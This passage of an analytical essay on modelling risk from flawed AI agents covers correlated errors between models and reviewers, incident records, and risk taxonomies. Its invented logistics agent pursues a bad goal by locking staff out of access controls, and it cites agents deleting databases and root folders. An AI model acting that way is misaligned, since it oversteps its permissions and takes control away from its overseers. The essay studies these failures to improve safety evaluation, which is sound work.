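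- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices would have matched a third of the time.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items on how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard formula, the panel was worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, where 0.391 is the average correlation between two judges' errors.
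- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, about 5%, which was more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

Some questions are hard, which would make models fail together even if they had nothing else in common. Kohli accounted for this by measuring an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. A few of Chen's 17 problems may have wrong answer keys. None of the studies tested whether models would approve the same destructive command, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents.

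The most worrying result for the long term may be Kim and colleagues' finding that the errors of more accurate models are more alike, even when different companies built the models. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Shared errors also matter when agents work separately. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, one hospital fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, nearby hospitals can take the patients. If the copies always fail together, most days pass without a failure, but about once every three years there is a catastrophe in which all 1,000 hospitals fail at the same time.

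Agents don't need to be copies for this to happen. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how errors could spread among agents that rely on each other and keep trusting each other even when some are doing harm.

One advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds a fault can correct it everywhere at once. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement also help. A spending cap or a 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent still applies when a language model is mistaken. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, match the ways agents can fail with technical controls, but they expect significant risk to remain even after an organisation has adopted several.

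### How reassuring is the record so far?

None of the agent accidents described earlier came close to causing severe harm. People lost files, databases and days of work. Stein also mentions agent mistakes that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which is serious but not a threat to humanity.

However, agents have been in wide use for only a few years. If honest mistakes had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 81% chance of getting through two years without one. The much longer record of human mistakes is better evidence, but people work slowly, often notice one another's errors and don't all have the same misconception at once.

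A clean record can also make people less careful. Someone who has approved a thousand harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely. *Normalisation of deviance* means that an unsafe practice comes to seem normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. The term comes from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that this is now happening in the AI industry.

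Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. The first is scientific research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. They suggest that an AI might have created "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, if scientists hadn't already warned about it. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push countries to deploy AI despite the risks.

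Their mitigations are weakest in these settings. Deploying in stages doesn't help if the first failure releases an organism that nobody can recall. A shield can only reject an action if its designers know the action is dangerous. And a country that fears falling behind a rival may be unwilling to keep AI out of high-stakes decisions.

Shah and colleagues are probably right that a single mistake in an ordinary setting is unlikely to cause severe harm. Their argument is much weaker for irreversible research, for weapons, and for essential services that all depend on the same model.

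### Mistakes in safety research

AI could also cause severe harm more slowly, by doing poor research on AI safety that people trust. Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to take on more of this research, because people will have little time to respond to new problems if AI speeds up its own development.

Research errors can be hard to notice. Customers complain when an agent deletes a database, but if an agent designs a flawed test for hidden goals, a model with a bad goal may pass it and go into use. Any disaster the model then causes will look like a case of misalignment, even though an honest mistake let it happen.

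Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 safety results a year, 50 of them wrong, and AI reviewers accept every correct result. If the reviewers miss 10% of the errors, they will also accept 5 wrong results, about 0.5% of all the results they accept. If they share the researchers' blind spots and miss 60%, they will accept 30 wrong results, or about 3%.

Even a low error rate matters, because a company's argument that a model is safe might rely on 20 such results. If the remaining errors are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong is about 10% with the better reviewers and 46% with the worse ones. Not every wrong result would make the model dangerous, and human researchers also publish errors. But AI could produce far more results than people have time to check.

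Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the errors that models share without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the models' written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both had accepted. It missed the rest because the models were consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

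A company could also plant known errors in the research and count how many the reviewers catch. This would directly estimate how often reviewers miss the kinds of error people already know to look for. It would be less useful for estimating how often they miss errors nobody has thought of, which human researchers would also be least likely to catch.

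## How should a risk model represent flawed agents?

A risk model describes how harm could arise, how likely it is, how bad it would be and what would reduce it. An estimate of how often reviewers miss errors is useful only if the model includes a place for it. Published lists of AI risks mostly separate unreliable AI from AI with bad goals, but the distinction is blurry in practice.

### What the lists do now

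The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 entries. Its *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the two entries that matter most here. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users, perhaps by deceiving people or seeking power. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions.

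*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on the 24 entries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

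On average, the experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 9% if they took cost-effective precautions. With those precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%. Lack of capability wasn't one of the five, so its estimate must be between 5% and 10%, within about four points of misalignment's.

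That may be weaker evidence for taking unreliability seriously than it looks, because the experts also put exposure to toxic content above 5% and so may have been reluctant to call anything unlikely. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The experts also drew the line between the two entries in different places. One, explaining a rating for misalignment, cited a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, reasoning that the agent was pursuing its own subtask, which conflicted with what people wanted. By that standard, the photographer's agent was misaligned too, although its only goal was to free disk space. Another expert, explaining a concern about lack of capability, blamed most performance failures on brittle behaviour or "misgeneralization". But the repository's full definition of misalignment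 lists goal misgeneralisation as one of its causes.

Each rating therefore probably includes some harm that belongs under the other, so adding the two would count that harm twice. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap, even though the experts had to rate them under distinct labels. They also didn't ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen.

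The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead treats a model's *propensities*, or tendencies, as possible sources of severe risk. Its list includes misalignment with human intent and power-seeking, but also hallucination and a lack of reliable performance. The Code's chapter on the most advanced models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, offers developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to identify and analyse severe risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that aren't.

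The Code separately requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk, but not unreliability. A developer may still consider unreliability, but could easily go through the whole description without asking whether a merely confused agent might get out of control.

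The Code also applies to models, not to the products that other companies build with them. Developers should consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. But the harm a flawed agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, and a customer may grant those long after the developer finishes the assessment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions, but discusses them separately. None of these documents explains how to calculate the danger from an agent that has a bad goal and is bad at pursuing it.

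### The logistics agent

An invented example can show how much the choice of model matters. An agent manages medical supplies at four depots. It can reroute lorries, order and destroy stock, and change who has access to the delivery schedule. Each year it destroys 5,000 batches of medicine that it believes have expired. Ten of those batches have not expired, and each mistake costs $1 million.

There is also a 10% chance that training has given the agent the bad goal of keeping its on-time delivery record high regardless of the harm. If it has this goal, it will try to lock the staff at each depot out of the schedule so that they can't add difficult deliveries. A successful lockout costs $100 million and a failed one costs $5 million. The agent isn't good at this, so each attempt has only a 5% chance of success.

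### Incompetence as a discount

The simplest option is to estimate the danger from a skilled agent with a bad goal, then reduce the estimate because this agent is less skilled. If a skilled agent would succeed in half of its lockouts, the expected cost over a year, in millions of dollars, is

0.1 × 4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20.

For the actual agent it is

0.1 × 4 × 0.05 × 100 = 2,

so incompetence earns a 90% discount.

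This calculation expresses the weaker-agent view in numbers. It is right about successful lockouts but omits wrong disposals, which cost $10 million a year, five times the total it reports. It also omits failed lockouts, whose expected cost is 0.1 × 4 × 0.95 × 5 = $1.9 million a year, almost as much as that of successful ones.

A model concerned only with AI taking control can legitimately leave out destroyed medicine. Even then, the discount is accurate only if incompetence doesn't change how often the agent tries to take control. An agent that overrates its chances may try more often than a skilled one, as in the earlier example of premature attempts.

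### Incompetence as an entry of its own

The MIT repository lists unreliability beside misalignment. For the logistics agent, this approach gives $2 million for lockouts and $10 million for wrong disposals, for a total of $12 million.

A separate entry for mistakes makes them harder to overlook and lets a company put someone in charge of them. The remedies also differ from those for misalignment. One expert in the Delphi study expected stress tests, fail-safe designs and human oversight to considerably reduce the harm from unreliable AI. Some experts who rated misalignment doubted that current methods would do much about it, although the panel's average estimate for that risk still fell by nearly half with precautions.

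But a separate entry for mistakes doesn't correct the entry for misalignment, which still contains the discount and leaves out the failed lockouts. Those failures don't clearly belong in either entry. They result from incompetence, but the agent was trying to do something harmful, so a team responsible for honest mistakes might reasonably say they aren't its problem.

A risk model can also count the same loss twice. Suppose the agent accepts a doubtful expiry date because clearing the shelf would improve its delivery record, and then destroys a good batch, causing a $1 million loss. One team could list the loss under false beliefs and the other could list it under bad goals.

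### Incompetence as a property of every pathway

The remaining option is to work through each way the agent could cause harm and ask what its incompetence changes. Engineers already use a diagram that suits this approach, the *bow-tie*, which puts a risk in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its possible consequences on the other. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products around AI agents, and had them draw a bow-tie for one risk. The developers then added controls to prevent the causes and limit the consequences. A false belief and a bad goal can both appear as causes of the same risk, so one diagram can cover both.

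For the logistics agent, the same five questions apply to both pathways:

| | Destroying good medicine by mistake | Locking staff out on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it try? | More often if it overrates its ability to read expiry records | More often if it overrates its chance of success |
| How often does the act work? | Almost always, because it has permission | Rarely, because it lacks the skill |
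| What does a failed attempt cost? | Very little, because the medicine survives | $5 million |
| Will anyone notice? | Perhaps only when a hospital runs short | Yes, but staff may take it for a glitch |
| What would help? | Better records, or a delay before disposal | Retraining, or removing its control over access |

The effect of incompetence depends on which skill the agent lacks. More of the medicine would survive if the agent were worse at carrying out disposals, but less would survive if it were worse at reading expiry records.

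Each attempted lockout has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = $9.75 million. If the agent tries once at each depot, the bad goal adds 0.1 × 4 × 9.75 = $3.9 million. Including the wrong disposals, the total is $13.9 million, which is close to the separate-entry figure of $12 million.

It would be far off if the agent kept trying. If the staff mistake each failure for a glitch and the agent tries 20 times over the year, the bad goal contributes $19.5 million and the total is $29.5 million. (This assumes that the staff regain control after any successful lockout.) If they recognise the first attempt as deliberate and shut the agent down, the bad goal contributes about $1 million and the total is about $11 million. The agent's goal and abilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the staff understand what the agent is doing.

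However, this option needs many more numbers, and in practice several would be guesses. Evaluators could also count the same evidence twice. If an agent gave up early in a test, an evaluator might reduce both its chance of success and its expected number of attempts. Finally, nobody may be in charge of a property that affects every pathway, a problem that giving the property its own entry would help address.

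A company that can't measure everything could reasonably use separate entries as an approximation, provided it has good reason to think that failed attempts do little damage and that its staff would recognise them.

### Why one capability setting isn't enough

Suppose the developer upgrades the logistics agent. It now destroys only one good batch a year instead of 10, but its lockouts succeed half the time instead of 5% of the time. Whether the upgrade makes the agent safer depends on how likely it is to have the bad goal. If it still tries once at each depot, the expected costs, in millions of dollars a year, are:

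| Chance of the bad goal | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 13.9 | 22.0 |

The upgrade reduces the total if the chance of a bad goal is below about 5.3%, and increases it otherwise. In every row of the table, the upgrade would appear to increase danger tenfold if the model counted only successful lockouts, and to decrease it tenfold if the model counted only mistakes.

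The best argument for modeling honest mistakes and bad goals separately is that greater capability should make mistakes rarer but a bad goal more dangerous. A single number for capability can't represent both effects. Modeling a flawed agent simply as a less capable one would assume that flawed agents are safer, which is the question at issue.

However, the argument shows only that the risk model needs two calculations, not that flawed agents are a separate kind of hazard. Working through each pathway gives the same two calculations.

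The MIT repository already treats capability in this way. Its entry for dangerous capabilities covers abilities such as deception and weapons development, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or a failure of the AI system. The experts rated it among the most severe of the 24 entries. By the same reasoning, a lack of ability can also make several kinds of harm worse.

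The argument also treats capability as a single quantity. Reading expiry records and getting around access controls are different skills, and a developer could improve the first without the second. The PocketOS agent could carry out a bad plan but didn't notice that it was bad, so a risk model should represent the ability to carry out a plan separately from the ability to recognize a bad one.

### What separate categories can hide

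Some real cases don't fit neatly into either category. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project, for example, may have been both a mistake and the product of a bad goal.

Splitting such cases into separate categories can hide a pattern. Suppose the logistics agent accepts doubtful expiry dates 16 times in a year, always when doing so would improve its record. Staff label eight incidents as data errors and eight as signs of a bad goal. If a different team handles each category and investigates only after ten incidents, neither team will investigate.

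Giving a problem its own category doesn't guarantee that it gets attention, either. Google DeepMind's safety plan listed mistakes as one of four areas of risk but then set them aside.

A better way to avoid both problems is to record what happened separately from why it happened. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) does something like this. Each risk has one entry, which lists the *mechanisms* through which the risk can occur. If auditors have no test for a mechanism, it stays on the list with a visible gap beside it. Eticas audits AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in promoting its taxonomy, but this part is useful to anyone.

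Their worked example is the leaking of personal data. A model might repeat private details that a user has just given it, or it might reproduce details from its training data. Both are leaks, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the second more strictly, because the user may have no idea that it could happen. A leak rate of 30% earns the worst score if the data comes from training, while data from the conversation has to leak 60% of the time. (They describe these thresholds as a first attempt.)

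For the logistics agent, the risk would be the destruction of good medicine, and the possible mechanisms would be a false belief, careless planning and a bad goal. Staff would record the $1 million loss only once, so that a wrong diagnosis would not affect the total. They would then list every mechanism that the evidence supports, including "unknown".

That would also suit incidents that nobody can yet explain. One of the IBM developers described an agent that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. People can record and block that behaviour before they know why the agent did it. They should still investigate the cause, because an agent with a bad goal may look for another way to achieve it.

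### What would an evaluator have to measure?

If incompetence only reduces the risk, an evaluator needs to know how likely the agent is to have a bad goal and how well it could carry out a harmful plan if it tried. The agent's everyday error rate is a poor guide to that ability, since the logistics agent could be very bad at reading expiry records but excellent at changing access permissions.

A separate entry for mistakes also requires the agent's error rate on actions that can't be undone, and evidence that the agent can tell when it might be wrong. Gathering this can take a lot of testing. Suppose destroying an expired batch saves $1,000, but destroying a good one loses $1 million. By the rule for risky attempts, the agent should destroy a batch only if it is at least 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 99.9%, sure that the batch has expired. The logistics agent is right 99.8% of the time,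 so its disposals lose about $1,000 each on average. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, it would have to complete about 3,000 test disposals without an error.

A pass mark is therefore meaningless unless we know how much harm a failure does. One of the developers in Lee and colleagues' study said that an agent scoring below 80% was "actively harming your system". That threshold is right if a failure loses four times as much as a success gains, but it would be far too low for disposing of medicine.

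Treating incompetence as a property of every pathway requires several further tests, which an evaluator could run in a simulated depot:

- *Stopping*: block a lockout or a disposal repeatedly and count how often the agent tries again. It also matters whether it asks for help or goes looking for someone else's password.
- *Response to corrected beliefs*: tell the agent that a batch is still good and see whether it leaves the batch alone. This is the belief test again, and it works better in both directions. If the agent readily believes that a batch has expired but resists equally good evidence that it hasn't, its goal may be shaping its beliefs.
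- *Cost of failure*: let some harmful attempts fail and add up what they break. A benchmark that records a failed attack as zero harm will miss this.
- *Visibility*: give real staff the records of failed lockouts, mixed with ordinary glitches, and count how many they recognise.

The evaluator should also vary the pressure on the agent, because an average can hide the most important result. In the data-leak example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed an email address when simply asked, but did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a leak and 84% of the time after seeing three. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result instead of the 45% average, which describes none of the three conditions. They also note whether the problem appears in one test or several. A logistics agent might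 similarly check every batch on a quiet day and hardly any when lorries are waiting.

Few companies seem ready to do all this. The 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study lacked reliable ways to test whether their safeguards worked. They often reduced risk by giving the agent less freedom or simpler goals, which also made it less useful. They all worked at one company, but a large one with an AI ethics board, so smaller companies may well be further behind.

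It makes sense to estimate the cost of failure first, because it determines how precise the other measurements have to be. If the depots kept each batch in quarantine for a week and a pharmacist checked it before disposal, a wrong decision might cost $2,000 instead of $1 million. The agent would then need to be only about 67% sure, and an evaluator could establish that with a few dozen tests instead of thousands. The quarantine would not prevent a lockout, so the evaluator would still have to find out whether the agent stops when someone blocks it.
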